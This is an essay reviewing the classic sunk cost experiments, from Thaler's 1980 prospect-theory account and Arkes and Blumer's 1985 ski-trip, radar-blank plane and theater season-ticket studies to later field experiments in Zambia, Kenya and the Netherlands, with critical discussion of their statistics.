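# The classic sunk cost experiments: Thaler 1980 and Arkes and Blumer 1985

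## Thaler's 1980 argument: why paying for a ticket makes people use it

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot recover. In standard economics, people should ignore sunk costs and consider only incremental costs and benefits, meaning those that still depend on the choice. A cost that is the same under every option is no reason to prefer one of them. The sunk cost effect is a greater tendency to use or continue something because one has already paid for it. Two papers made it a standard topic in economics and psychology. The American economist Richard Thaler proposed the effect and a theory of it in 1980. The psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested it in 1985 with questionnaires and with theater season tickets at different prices.

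The rule excludes only treating a past payment as a reason in itself to go to a game. If the owner of a $40 ticket can still sell it at the arena door for $15, only $25 is sunk. The other $15 is a cost of going, and it is the same for someone who got the ticket as a present. People can also learn from a price, or economize next week because they spent too much this week, without breaking the rule.

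Thaler's question came from a canceled trip. In *From Cashews to Nudges*, the written version of his Nobel lecture, Thaler (2018) recalled that someone gave him and his friend Jeffrey two tickets to a professional basketball game in Buffalo, about an hour and a quarter by car from Rochester, where he was a graduate student. There was a snowstorm on the day of the game, and they stayed home. Jeffrey, who was not an economist, pointed out that they would have gone if they had paid full price for the tickets. Thaler thought people did behave this way, but he could not reconcile it with the theory he was studying. Paying would not have changed the drive or the game, and the money would have been gone whether or not they went.

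For a while Thaler had a list of such stories and no idea what to do with them. By his own account, he was helped by the work of the Israeli psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had found that people err in predictable directions. Economists could tolerate random mistakes, which cancel out on average, but a theory that ignores systematic mistakes will mispredict what people do.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), which awards the economics prize, traces Thaler's program to a single article, *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice* (Thaler, 1980). ("Positive" is economists' term for descriptive.) Thaler objected that economists used the same theory, in which a consumer weighs everything correctly and picks the best option, to describe how people ought to choose and to predict how they do choose. The theory is a reasonable account of how people ought to choose,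 but Thaler argued that its predictions fail systematically in certain well-defined situations, including those involving sunk costs, neglect of opportunity costs, and trouble with self-control.

Thaler gave two examples of people who do not ignore sunk costs. A family pays $40 for tickets to a basketball game 60 miles from home. On the day of the game they drive there through a snowstorm, though they say they would have stayed home if the tickets had been a gift. A man pays a $300 yearly fee to join a tennis club and develops tennis elbow after two weeks. He keeps playing in pain because he does not want to waste the $300.

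Thaler drew from these examples the general hypothesis that paying for the right to use a good or service makes a person use it at a higher rate, other things being equal. This has an odd consequence for pricing. If the tennis club raises its fee, some members will leave. On the standard theory, those who stay will play about as much as before, since the fee is the same however often they play, and total use of the courts will fall. But if the higher fee makes each remaining member play more, as Thaler's hypothesis implies, total use could rise.

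### The snowstorm in prospect theory

Thaler explained the effect using prospect theory, the account of choice that Kahneman and Tversky had published in 1979. They had developed it for gambles, and he applied it to choices that don't involve a gamble. The theory's value function, written v, is a curve that turns gains and losses into felt value. People measure outcomes as changes from some reference point, such as what they have now. The curve is steeper for losses than for gains, so losing $10 hurts more than gaining $10 pleases. It also flattens as gains or losses grow, so the difference between $10 and $20 seems larger than the difference between $1,010 and $1,020.

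Now take the family. Let g be the gain from seeing the game and c the cost of driving through the storm. Suppose that with free tickets they would be exactly indifferent between going and staying home. The pleasure of the game then just offsets the misery of the drive:

v(g) = −v(−c)

Suppose instead that they have paid $40. If they stay home, they have lost $40 and have nothing to show for it, which is worth v(−40). If they go, they enjoy the game, and they bear the $40 and the storm together, which is worth v(g) + v(−(c + 40)). Thaler's result is that going now wins:

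v(g) + v(−(c + 40)) > v(−40)

This happens because the curve flattens as losses grow. Once the family is already down $40, the storm hurts less than it would have alone, while the game is just as enjoyable.

There was no good estimate of the curve in 1980, but Tversky and Kahneman supplied one in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). The value of a gain is the amount raised to the power 0.88, and the value of a loss is the same figure multiplied by −2.25. Suppose the storm is as bad as losing $10. On its own it is worth about −17.1, so the game must be worth 17.1 for a family with free tickets to be indifferent about going. If the family has already spent $40, staying home is worth −57.8. Going is worth 17.1 for the game and −70.4 for the combined loss of $50, a total of −53.3, so the family goes. The storm adds only about 12.5 to their pain instead of 17.1, and that difference of about 4.5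 is the whole sunk cost effect.

The effect is modest. On these figures, a family with free tickets will put up with a storm as bad as losing up to $10, while a family that paid $40 will put up with one as bad as losing up to about $13.70. The payment changes behavior only for storms between those two limits, so an experimenter who wants to detect the effect needs people who are close to undecided. The advantage of going also grows more slowly than the price, from about 3.6 for a $20 ticket to 4.5 for a $40 ticket and 5.4 for an $80 ticket.

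The sunk cost effect in this derivation comes from the curvature of the value function for losses. Loss aversion, the extra steepness of the curve for losses, plays no part, though people often attribute the effect to it. If the curve for losses were straight but kept the 2.25, a loss of $50 would hurt exactly as much as a loss of $40 plus a loss of $10, and the family would again be indifferent.

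### Which losses go together

The calculation assumes that the family treats the ticket and the storm as a single loss of $50, an assumption the value function does not supply. Suppose the family instead feels two losses, one of $40 from the day they bought the tickets and one of $10 from the drive. Going is then worth 17.1 − 17.1 − 57.8 = −57.8, the same as staying home, and the sunk cost effect disappears. The curve, the prices and the weather are the same in both calculations, so the effect depends on which losses the family adds together before applying the curve.

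This grouping was later called mental accounting. It is the way people sort costs and benefits in their heads, and it determines which losses they feel together. The 1980 derivation uses the idea, but the name comes from later papers. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, used it for the process by which people organize the outcomes of transactions, and said that it explains some anomalies of consumer behavior. Thaler put the term in the title of a 1985 article, and in his lecture he cited that article and one from 1999 for the term, but not the 1980 article.

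By the time of the lecture his explanation had also changed, and the change is larger than it looks. Thaler had long wondered when a cost counts as a loss at all. Paying $10 for lunch at the usual price does not feel like dropping a $10 bill in the street, because the diner gets something back. Tickets bought at the expected price are likewise neither a pleasure nor a pain. A snowstorm threatens this arrangement: if the family stays home, they must recognize the purchase as a loss. Going to the game spares them that. (He thought the same reasoning might account for the length of the American involvement in Vietnam, which is a good deal to ask of a basketball ticket.)

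In the 1980 version, the family feels the $40 as a loss whether they go or not, and if they go, that loss makes the storm feel less bad. In the lecture's version, they feel the loss only if they stay home. With the same numbers, going is now worth 17.1 − 17.1 = 0 and staying is worth −57.8, so the family would drive through any storm up to one as bad as losing $53.70. That limit is nearly four times the one in the earlier version, though the curve and the ticket are the same. The lecture's version also works without the curve flattening. So "prospect theory explains the sunk cost effect" can refer to at least two explanations, which predict effects of different strengths.

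Thaler's later research with the psychologist Eric Johnson cast doubt on the 1980 version. They tested the idea that people group gains and losses in whatever way makes them feel best. If the curve flattens for losses, people should prefer to combine them, since one loss of $50 then hurts less than separate losses of $40 and $10. Thaler reported in the lecture that their subjects "soundly rejected" this prediction. The subjects preferred to keep losses apart, whether small or large, related or unrelated. If they were right about their own feelings, and losses do hurt more in combination, the inequality reverses, and having paid for the ticket should make the family less willing to go out in the snow.

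This counts against the derivation but may not refute it. The study of preferences shows how people would like to treat their losses, but not whether a family can keep the ticket and the drive separate when the storm has forced them to think about both at once. Still, the derivation's assumption that they combine the two needs its own evidence, and the snowstorm story provides none.

### The evidence in 1980

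The available evidence came from research on other questions, some of it by Kahneman and Tversky. In one problem from their 1979 paper, respondents imagined that they had been given 1,000 Israeli pounds, then chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. 84 percent took the sure 500. Other respondents imagined a gift of 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69 percent of them took the gamble. Counting the gift, both groups chose between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. The majority choice reversed because one version offered gains and the other losses.

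This is strong support for the value function but mixed evidence for the sunk cost effect. Respondents reached opposite answers because they ignored the earlier gift and considered only what was still to be decided. Thaler's family has to do the reverse and count an earlier payment in a new decision.

Racetracks offered a better parallel. Kahneman and Tversky had noted that bettors turn increasingly to longshots as the day goes on. By the last race most of them are losing, and a small bet on a longshot could get them back to even. Suppose a bettor who is $90 down considers a $10 bet with a one-in-ten chance of a $90 profit. We can value the bet using the 1992 estimates again and weighting the outcomes simply by their probabilities. If each race is a separate account, the bet is worth about −10.1, against zero for not betting, so the bettor declines it. If the whole day is one account, betting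 is worth about −116.5 and going home −118.0, so the bettor takes it. Here people do seem to carry past losses into the next choice, although those who stay for the last race may be the ones who liked longshots all along.

The social psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills ran the only proper experiment of the three. In 1959 they tested whether people value a group more if they suffered to get into it. They recruited 63 college women for a discussion group on the psychology of sex and assigned them at random to a severe initiation, a mild one or none. The severe initiation required reading obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, while the mild one used tamer words. All the women then listened to a recording, made as dull as possible, of what they thought was their new group. The women given the severe initiation rated it most highly.

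Because the women were assigned to the initiations at random, the result cannot come from keener women choosing the harder one. But the women endured embarrassment instead of paying money, and Aronson and Mills measured liking, not use. They also explained the result differently from Thaler. They thought that people are uncomfortable with having suffered for something dull, and relieve the discomfort by deciding that it was not so dull. In Thaler's notation, paying would raise g itself. The family would go to the game because they had convinced themselves it would be better, not because they had added up their losses.

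Thaler lacked a measurement of how the price people pay for something affects how much they use it, and he saw why ordinary market data would not provide one. People who pay to join a tennis club probably like tennis more than people who do not, and would play more anyway. The same selection effect biases comparisons between expensive clubs and cheap ones. Suppose a club has 100 members, half of whom play 60 times a year and half 20 times, for an average of 40. If the club raises its fee and 30 of the casual players quit, the average rises to almost 49, although nobody is playing more than before. A rise in total use would be better evidence, since departures can only reduce the total, but it might happen only because the courts had become easier to book. The snowstorm story avoids the selection problem by comparing the same family in two cases, one where it pays and one where it does not,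 so its taste for basketball is the same in both. In a market, each family pays only one price, and it chooses to pay it. An observer can expect those who paid more and those who paid less to have been equally keen to begin with only if chance sets the price, as when a seller hands out discounts at random.

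## The 1985 questionnaires: the ski trips and the radar-blank plane

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports ten experiments on Thaler's hypothesis. It defines the effect more broadly than Thaler did, including investments of time and effort as well as money, so the definition covers a failing research project or an unhappy relationship in addition to a tennis club membership.

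One of the ten experiments used real theater tickets. The other nine were questionnaires, in which college students in Ohio and Oregon read a short imagined situation and said what they would do. No student answered more than one question, so nobody could compare two versions of a story and try to be consistent. The students had no money at stake, but Arkes and Blumer noted that other researchers had repeated questionnaire studies with real stakes and got the same results.

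You may want to answer the two main questions before looking at the table. In the first, you pay $100 for a weekend ski trip to Michigan. Some weeks later you pay $50 for another, to Wisconsin, which you expect to enjoy more. Then you notice that both trips are on the same weekend, and you cannot sell or return either ticket. Which trip do you take?

In the second scenario, you are president of an airline company that has put $10 million into developing a "radar-blank" plane, which conventional radar cannot detect. When the project is 90 percent complete, another firm starts selling a radar-blank plane that is much faster and far more economical than yours. Do you spend the last 10 percent of the research funds to finish your plane?

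Other students read a version of the plane story in which the company had spent nothing on the plane. An employee suggests using the last $1 million of the research funds to develop a radar-blank plane, but the rival is already selling its better plane. The table gives the answers to these questions and several variations.

| Experiment | Situation | Answer counted | Number | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
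| 1 | Paid for both ski trips | Takes the $100 trip | 33 of 61 | 54 |
| 9 | Won a free ski trip | Takes the $100 trip | 44 of 86 | 51 |
| 10 | Same question as Experiment 1 | Takes the $100 trip | 61 of 181 | 34 |
| 3 | Plane 90% complete | Invests | 41 of 48 | 85 |
| 3 | New plane for $1 million | Invests | 10 of 60 | 17 |
| 5 | New plane for $10 million | Invests | 10 of 60 | 17 |
| 8 | "Acme" plane 90% complete | Invests | 37 of 58 | 64 |
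| 8 | New "Acme" plane for $1 million | Invests | 2 of 37 | 5 |

### The ski trips

The $150 is gone whichever trip you take, so on the standard theory everyone should choose Wisconsin. Only 46 percent did, with a 99 percent confidence interval of 30 to 62 percent, and Arkes and Blumer concluded that the prediction of 100 percent had failed. They attributed the failure to the larger sunk cost of the Michigan trip.

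Every respondent had paid $100 for one trip and $50 for the other, and no comparison group had paid the same for both. The prediction that everyone would choose Wisconsin fails if a few people misread the question, or if some Ohio students like the idea of skiing in neighboring Michigan. The result shows that many people did not choose Wisconsin, but it does not show that the money was the reason.

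Experiment 9 comes close to supplying the missing group, because nobody in it has paid anything. A disk jockey calls to say that you have won a free ski trip to either Michigan or Wisconsin. You think you will prefer Wisconsin. A travel agent then tells you that the Michigan trip is worth $100 and the Wisconsin trip $50. Of the students, 51 percent still chose Michigan, compared with 54 percent in Experiment 1.

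Arkes and Blumer designed this version to test whether the sunk cost effect weakens when people's own money is not at stake. The two results did not differ significantly, so they reported only equivocal support for the idea that personal involvement strengthens the effect. But a free prize involves no investment, so by their own definition the prizewinners could not show a sunk cost effect. It makes more sense to treat them as a control group. The share choosing Michigan was 3 percentage points higher among people who had paid for the trips than among the prizewinners. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points lower to 19 points higher. Paying may well have had some effect, but these two experiments do not show one.

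The half of the prizewinners who chose the trip they expected to enjoy less may have taken its higher price as a sign of quality. They only "think" they will prefer Wisconsin, and a trip that costs twice as much might have better slopes or a better hotel. Arkes and Blumer raised the same concern about the plane, but not about the ski trips.

This explanation suits Experiment 9 better than Experiment 1. The prizewinners form a preference and then learn the prices, which gives them a reason to reconsider. The buyers knew both prices all along, so they should already have taken them into account in expecting to enjoy Wisconsin more. Perceived quality may therefore have produced the split in Experiment 9 and sunk costs the split in Experiment 1, with the two matching by coincidence. The prizewinners may also have felt that giving up the more valuable trip would be a waste, but that would mean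 people can dislike waste without having paid for anything. A better test would offer identical goods bought at different prices, as Arkes and Blumer did later in the paper with two TV dinners.

Experiment 10 makes the ski trip results even harder to interpret. Arkes and Blumer gave the original question to another 181 students, and only 34 percent chose Michigan. That is 20 points lower than in Experiment 1, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 200 tries. In this experiment, people who had paid for the expensive trip were also less likely to choose it than the prizewinners were. This is no reason to believe in a reverse sunk cost effect, since Arkes and Blumer did not report randomly assigning students to the different experiments. But if two groups of students can differ by 20 points on the same question, a difference of 3 points between two groups answering different questions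 is very weak evidence that the change in the question mattered.

### What the last million buys

Arkes and Blumer considered the ski trips a relatively pure demonstration and the plane a less pure one, because the decision about the plane was more complicated. But the plane questionnaire had a comparison group, which the ski trips lacked. In the first group, 85 percent of the students said they would finish the old plane, while 17 percent of the comparison group said they would start a new one.

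The two versions differ in more than the sunk cost, however. The unfinished plane will be a $10 million product and the new one only a $1 million product, which respondents might have expected to be inferior. Arkes and Blumer addressed this problem in Experiment 5, in which the new plane cost $10 million. Again 10 of 60 students said yes. Arkes and Blumer concluded that the sunk cost was the critical difference between the original versions.

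But Experiment 5 fixed one mismatch by introducing another. To finish the old plane, the company spends about $1 million and gets a $10 million plane. In the first comparison it spends $1 million for a $1 million plane, and in the second it spends $10 million for a $10 million plane. Arkes and Blumer never asked anyone without a sunk cost whether to spend $1 million for a $10 million plane.

This matters because such a plane could be a bargain. Suppose that a "financial success" is a plane that earns back its full development cost, that a failure earns nothing, and that the chance of success is 34 percent. Finishing the old plane then costs $1 million and brings in $3.4 million on average. The new $1 million plane brings in $340,000 on average, and the new $10 million plane brings in $3.4 million. A president who ignored sunk costs entirely would finish the old plane and start neither of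 the new ones, which matches the majority answers to the three questions.

Arkes and Blumer wrote that there was no obvious economic reason to complete the project, but one fairly obvious reason is that most of the work has been done. Few students are likely to have weighed the last million against what the finished plane might earn, though, and a plane that is slower and less economical than its rival may earn back nothing. Many respondents may have been trying to rescue the $10 million. From the answers alone, we cannot distinguish them from respondents who thought the last million was worth spending.

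For a fair comparison, another group could read about a company that had received the same unfinished plane for free, perhaps from a bankrupt partner, and would need to spend $1 million to finish it. The two companies would then face the same costs and prospects, and would differ only in what they had already paid.

Even that would not show how much of the effect comes from the money spent and how much from being nearly done. "90 percent complete" describes progress as well as spending, and people may want to finish something because it is nearly finished, however much they have spent. An experimenter would have to vary the two independently, for example by describing a project that has used 90 percent of its budget but is only half built.

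A later study shows how easily the two get mixed up. In the second of the two experiments in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel (2000) told some students that the company had already put 90 percent of its research money into the plane, and told others 10 percent. In the 90 percent group, 63 of 109 students would spend the rest of the money, against 45 of 121 in the 10 percent group. Arkes and Hutzel regarded this as a replication of the usual sunk cost effect. But the groups also differed in how much the company had left to spend, which was 10 percent of the money in the first group and 90 percent in the second.

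The students' estimates show why that could matter. Both groups thought that a fully funded plane had a nearly 70 percent chance of success. Without further funding, they put the chance at 51 percent for the project that had used most of its money and 29 percent for the one that had barely begun. The last 10 percent of the money therefore raised the estimated chance by 17 percentage points for the nearly finished project, while the last 90 percent raised it by 40 points for the other. The gain per dollar was almost four times as large for the nearly finished project. Arkes and Hutzel mentioned the desire to avoid the appearance of waste as a possible cause of the effect, along with the desire to complete a project, an idea they took from earlier work by Garland and Conlon.

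### Optimism about the plane

The people who wanted to finish the plane might have thought it would succeed, or they might have gone on "grimly", as Arkes and Blumer put it, despite terrible odds. In Experiment 4, Arkes and Blumer had new students each read one of the two original plane stories and rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The 76 students who read about the unfinished plane gave an average of 41.0, and the 82 who read about the new plane gave 34.0. The difference was just large enough to be statistically significant.

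Arkes and Blumer called the higher estimate inflated, which assumes that the two planes had equally good prospects. But by the time a plane is 90 percent built, most of the things that can go wrong in development have been ruled out, so an estimate 7 points higher than for an employee's suggestion seems reasonable. Arkes and Blumer were more cautious about cause and effect, and said that optimism might lead people to invest, follow from the decision to invest, or do both.

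Arkes and Hutzel tried to find out which. In their first experiment, 148 students read one of four versions of the plane story. Two versions added that the marketing department, whose past estimates had been very accurate, gave the plane a 34 percent chance of financial success. If people continue because they have become too optimistic, stating the chance of success should shrink the effect.

Giving students the marketing estimate of a 34 percent chance of success made little difference. Among those who saw it, 26 of 37 would finish the old plane and 11 of 38 would start a new one, a gap of 41 percentage points. Among those who didn't, 24 of 37 would finish the old plane and 7 of 36 would start a new one, a gap of 45 points. The students who saw the estimate mostly accepted it, and their own estimates for the old and new planes were almost the same (37 and 35 percent). So people do not need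 to be more optimistic about the old plane to prefer it. The students may still have had a good reason to prefer it, because a 34 percent chance of success is worth more when the success is a $10 million plane than when it is a $1 million plane, and Arkes and Hutzel kept that difference between the stories.

In the second experiment, with 90 and 10 percent already spent, half the students estimated the chance of success before deciding whether to invest and half afterward. Estimates averaged 50 percent before the decision and 57 percent after it. Arkes and Hutzel concluded that people first decide to invest and then raise their estimates to justify the decision.

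This conclusion does not fit the rest of their data very well. Of the 230 students they analyzed, 122 decided not to invest. These students could justify their decision by thinking less of the project, so asking for estimates after the decision should have lowered theirs and raised those of the students who invested. Arkes and Hutzel found no significant sign of this. Their first experiment is good evidence that the effect does not require optimism, but the evidence that optimism is a rationalization is much weaker.

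### Somebody else's plane

If people persist because they hate to admit they wasted money, they should persist more when the mistake was their own. Arkes and Blumer tested this with both the ski trips and the plane. In Experiment 8, the reader is no longer the president, and the money belongs to the Acme Airline Company. Only 64 percent of the students thought Acme should finish its plane, compared with 85 percent when the reader was the president. Arkes and Blumer took this significant difference as a sign that personal involvement makes people more prone to the effect, though the effect remained very strong without it.

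However, the students were also less willing to have Acme start a new plane. Only 5 percent favored it, compared with 17 percent in the original version. They seem to have been more reluctant to spend Acme's money on anything. Involvement strengthens the sunk cost effect only if it widens the gap between finishing and starting. The gap was 69 percentage points for the president and 58 for Acme, and with samples this small that difference could easily be chance. Measured in odds, the effect was no weaker for Acme. The odds of investing were about 29 times higher for the unfinished plane than for the new one when the reader was president, and about 31 times higher when the company was Acme.

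The question about Acme's new plane was also carelessly worded. It starts in the third person but ends by asking whether "you" should invest "your" research funds. Arkes and Blumer considered the plane and ski results together and wisely drew no firm conclusion about involvement.

### Do economics courses help?

Arkes and Blumer concluded from Experiment 10 that general instruction in economics does not lessen the sunk cost effect, even though economics students learn that sunk costs are irrelevant. The experiment compared three groups, totaling 181 students. The first group was 61 students in an economics course who had covered sunk cost in their textbook and lectures earlier that semester. Their own professor handed out the questionnaire in class, which was a strong hint that the concept applied, but 33 percent of them still chose the $100 ski trip. Among psychology students, 32 percent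 of the 59 who had taken an economics course chose it, as did 36 percent of the 61 who had not.

The data are too weak to support that conclusion. With about 60 students in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect the effect of a course, even one that cut the share choosing Michigan by as much as 20 percentage points. Students also chose whether to study economics. And the ski question may not measure the effect of sunk costs. If someone picks Michigan because a $100 trip sounds better than a $50 one, a lecture on sunk costs gives them no reason to change their mind.

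Later researchers got more encouraging results by teaching people directly. Larrick and colleagues (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, studied people with extensive formal training in the cost-benefit rules of economics and gave brief training to randomly chosen beginners. In both groups, training affected how people reasoned and how they said they behaved. Random assignment makes the beginners' result more convincing than a comparison between students who did and did not sign up for economics, although people may describe their own behavior too favorably.

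A recent classroom study is closer to what Arkes and Blumer did. In *Does Learning Economics Make You Less Susceptible to the Sunk Cost Fallacy?*, Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer (2025) surveyed 256 students in an introductory course at the University of Texas at Austin. They asked eight questions that Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had used to measure susceptibility in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*. Students answered on the first day of class and again about halfway through the semester, just after a 10-to-12-minute lesson on sunk costs that included the songs "Let It Go" and "Closing Time". The average score fell from 10.5 to 8.9 on a scale from 0 to 40, where higher scores mean greater susceptibility.

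Scores fell by 1.9 points among students who had taken economics before and by 1.0 among the smaller group who had not. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. A bigger problem is that every student took the lesson, so there is no untaught group to show how much scores would have fallen anyway after half a semester of economics and a second look at the same questions. The students also answered minutes after hearing what the mistake was. Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer repeated the survey in the final week of the semester to see whether the lesson had lasted, but only 113 students took part, many of them with low grades and a need for participation points, and the results were too unreliable to use.

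## The theater season-ticket experiment and the field experiments that followed

The people who answered the questionnaires didn't pay for anything, but those in Experiment 2 were spending their own money. Arkes and Blumer varied the price of 1982-83 season tickets at the Ohio University Theater ticket window. They predicted that people who paid less would go to fewer plays.

The first 60 buyers took part. After each buyer said they wanted a season ticket, the seller sold them one at the normal price of $15 or at a discounted price of $13 or $8, following a random order fixed beforehand. The seller told buyers who got a discount that it was part of a promotion by the theater department. The tickets were color-coded by price, so Arkes and Blumer could collect the stubs after each of the ten plays and count how many tickets each group had used.

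Six of the 60 buyers came as couples, and Arkes and Blumer decided at the time of sale to exclude them. Partners with different discounts would decide together whether to go to a play, so their attendance would not show how each of them responded to their own ticket price.

This procedure removes the selection problem that Thaler had seen in market data. The discounts could not attract less enthusiastic buyers, because nobody knew about them before asking for a ticket. All three groups were people ready to buy, presumably at $15, who were randomly assigned a price. Once they had their tickets, going to a play cost all of them the same.

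| Price paid | Subscribers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

### A gap of fourteen tickets

Over the first five plays, full-price subscribers used about 0.8 more tickets each than subscribers in either discount group. Arkes and Blumer attributed the difference to the full-price subscribers' larger sunk cost and thought it particularly noteworthy that the effect lasted six months after the purchase.

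The statistical evidence is less impressive. In an analysis of variance, which tests all the groups and both halves of the season together, price had no significant effect. The only significant result was that people used fewer tickets in the second half (2.09 on average, down from 3.57). The first-half result comes from two planned comparisons of the $15 group with each discount group. Both reached the conventional .05 level only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, the p-values are about .08 and .07. The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval in which the $15 group used between 0.1 fewer and 1.7 more tickets than the $13 group.

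A one-tailed test is defensible because Arkes and Blumer made their prediction in advance. Pooling the two discount groups would also bring the difference in the first half of the season close to the .05 level on a two-tailed test. But this evidence is still borderline, and it comes from the half with the larger difference.

The $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one, which is also odd. Suppose that going out to the theater is as much trouble as losing $2. On the 1992 estimates of the value function, that trouble feels like a loss of 2.84 to someone who has already paid $15, 2.89 to someone who has paid $13, and 3.04 to someone who has paid $8. If Thaler's 1980 account is right, the larger discount should matter more than four times as much as the smaller one, and neither should matter much. The $2 discount makes the trouble feel less than 2 percent worse, yet the people who got it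 used 19 percent fewer tickets. They may have been responding to the discount itself, whatever its size, since a promotion can suggest that a theater is struggling to fill its seats.

Another objection is that people who saved money on their tickets could spend it on other entertainment. Arkes and Blumer replied that $2 was only about 6 cents a week over the course of the experiment. That is too little to explain why the $13 group attended fewer plays. The same oddity also weakens this objection, because the $8 group saved more but missed no more plays than the $13 group.

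Arkes and Blumer counted tickets, however, and each season ticket came with two extras for bringing guests to any play. A subscriber who took two friends to the opening play therefore used three tickets that evening. The first-half gap amounts to about 14 tickets for the full-price group, which had 36 guest tickets in total, so some of the gap could reflect guests' attendance rather than subscribers' own. The analysis also required a count for each subscriber, but the ticket colors identified only the groups, and Arkes and Blumer did not explain how they got the individual counts.

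In the second half of the season the gaps shrank to 0.44 and 0.10 tickets, and neither was significant. Gourville and Soman (1998) proposed in *Payment Depreciation* that people gradually adapt to a past payment, so that it has less and less influence on whether they use what they bought. They found evidence of this in experiments on consumer transactions. The theater results are consistent with this idea but are only weak evidence for it, because the analysis of variance did not show a significant change in the gap between the two halves. Attendance had also fallen in every group, which left less room for a difference between groups.

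### Two prices for one bottle

More than twenty years after the season-ticket experiment, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro could find no other field experiment on the sunk cost effect when they wrote *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2007). They were responding to a dispute over whether charities should charge for health products in poor countries. Supporters of charging argued that people often don't use what they get for free. People who paid might use a product more because they had paid for it, which would be a sunk cost effect, or the price might only put off people who would never have used it. Ashraf and colleagues designed an experiment to measure both effects.

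In 2006 Ashraf and colleagues sent marketers door to door in Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, to sell Clorin, a bleach solution for disinfecting drinking water. One bottle treats about a month's supply for a family of six and cost around 800 kwacha, or 25 US cents, in shops. The marketers offered 1,004 households a single bottle each, at a random price between 300 and 800 kwacha. A woman who agreed to buy then received a sealed envelope containing a surprise discount, also random, which made the bottle free in four cases out of ten. She paid the remaining price, wrote the amount on a receipt and signed it, which they hoped would fix the price in her mind.

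Suppose two households both agree to pay 700 kwacha, but after opening their envelopes, one pays 600 and the other pays nothing. Both were willing to buy at the same price, so if households that pay 600 use more Clorin on average, the payment must be the reason. Now suppose two households both pay 200 kwacha, but one had agreed to pay 300 and the other 700. Their sunk costs are equal, so if households that agreed to 700 use more Clorin, it is because the higher offer price had already put off less interested buyers.

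About two weeks later, surveyors asked the women whether they were treating their drinking water, and tested the water for chlorine. Selection clearly mattered. For every extra 100 kwacha that buyers had agreed to pay, the share who said they were treating their water rose by 3.7 percentage points and the share with chlorine in their water by 3.2 points. Every extra 100 kwacha they actually paid changed the first share by only +1.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.6) and the second by −0.7 points (−3.3 to 1.9).

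These intervals exclude a sunk cost effect as large as the best estimates of the selection effect, but not a smaller one. The selection estimates are also uncertain, and when Ashraf and colleagues tested directly whether the two effects differed in size, the difference was not significant at the .05 level.

The Lusaka experiment avoids one weakness of the theater study. In Ohio, the only comparison that showed a difference was between buyers who got a discount and buyers who did not. Ashraf and colleagues never had to make that comparison, because every buyer in Lusaka got a discount of at least 100 kwacha.

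Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?*, used surprise discounts in the same way at prenatal clinics in western Kenya that sold insecticide-treated mosquito nets for 10 to 40 shillings (15 to 60 US cents). On randomly chosen days, women who had put their money on the counter could draw an envelope that might make the net cheaper or free. Surveyors later visited them at home. For every extra 10 shillings a woman had paid, she was 3 percentage points less likely to be using the net, with a confidence interval from 16 points less likely to 10 points more likely. Few women had bought nets at the higher prices, so this test included only 132 women and could easily have missed a moderate sunk cost effect.

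### People who would finish the juice

An average effect near zero could hide a minority of people who respond to what they have paid. To look for them, Ashraf and colleagues ended their survey by asking people whether they would finish a bottle of juice they had bought if they found they didn't really like the taste. Twelve percent said yes for a 500-kwacha bottle, 14 percent for a 1,000-kwacha bottle, and 32 percent for a 5,000-kwacha bottle.

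About a fifth of the buyers said they would finish a more expensive bottle but not a cheaper one. If vignettes predict behavior, these households should have used more Clorin when they had paid more for it. For every extra 100 kwacha they paid, they were 3.5 percentage points more likely to say they were treating their water, but 1.1 points less likely to have chlorine in it. Neither effect was statistically significant, so the vignette did not identify people who respond to sunk costs. But with only 113 such households, the test was too small to show that it can't. The confidence intervals include increases of up to 10 points on the first measure and 5 on the second.

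Ketel, Linde and colleagues had more success with the juice question in *Tuition Fees and Sunk-cost Effects* (2016). They studied Dutch university students who had signed up for extra tutorials, mostly in statistics and mathematics. The full fee for four or five weekly sessions was €60 to €75, due in cash at the first session. Before paying, each student drew an envelope that set the price at the full fee, €10 less, only €10, or nothing. The researchers found no support for a sunk cost effect on attendance or exam performance in the whole sample, but the results were consistent with one for students whose answers about the juice marked them as prone to it.

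An earlier version, *Tuition Fees as a Commitment Device* (Ketel, Linde and colleagues, 2014), reports that prone students who paid nothing had an attendance rate 11 percentage points lower than those who paid in full, and were 28 points less likely to attend every session. Among the other students, those who paid nothing attended slightly more, but the difference was not significant. The gap among prone students was negligible at the second session and reached 26 points at the last. If they had been getting used to the payment, as Gourville and Soman proposed, the gap should have narrowed, though a month may be too short for that.

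This result may not contradict the Zambian one, because the two studies defined prone people differently. Ashraf and colleagues counted only people whose answer depended on the price of the juice. Ketel and colleagues also counted students who showed no sensitivity to price, since they would finish a €1 bottle as readily as a €5 one. Including these students helps explain why 45 percent of the sample qualified.

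Larger discounts significantly raised the other students' attendance at the last session, which is also puzzling. Paying more might have led students to take on extra paid work and miss class, but Ketel and colleagues looked for such an income effect and found no sign of one. Because attendance moved in opposite directions in the two halves of the sample and barely changed on average, some of the change in both halves may be noise.

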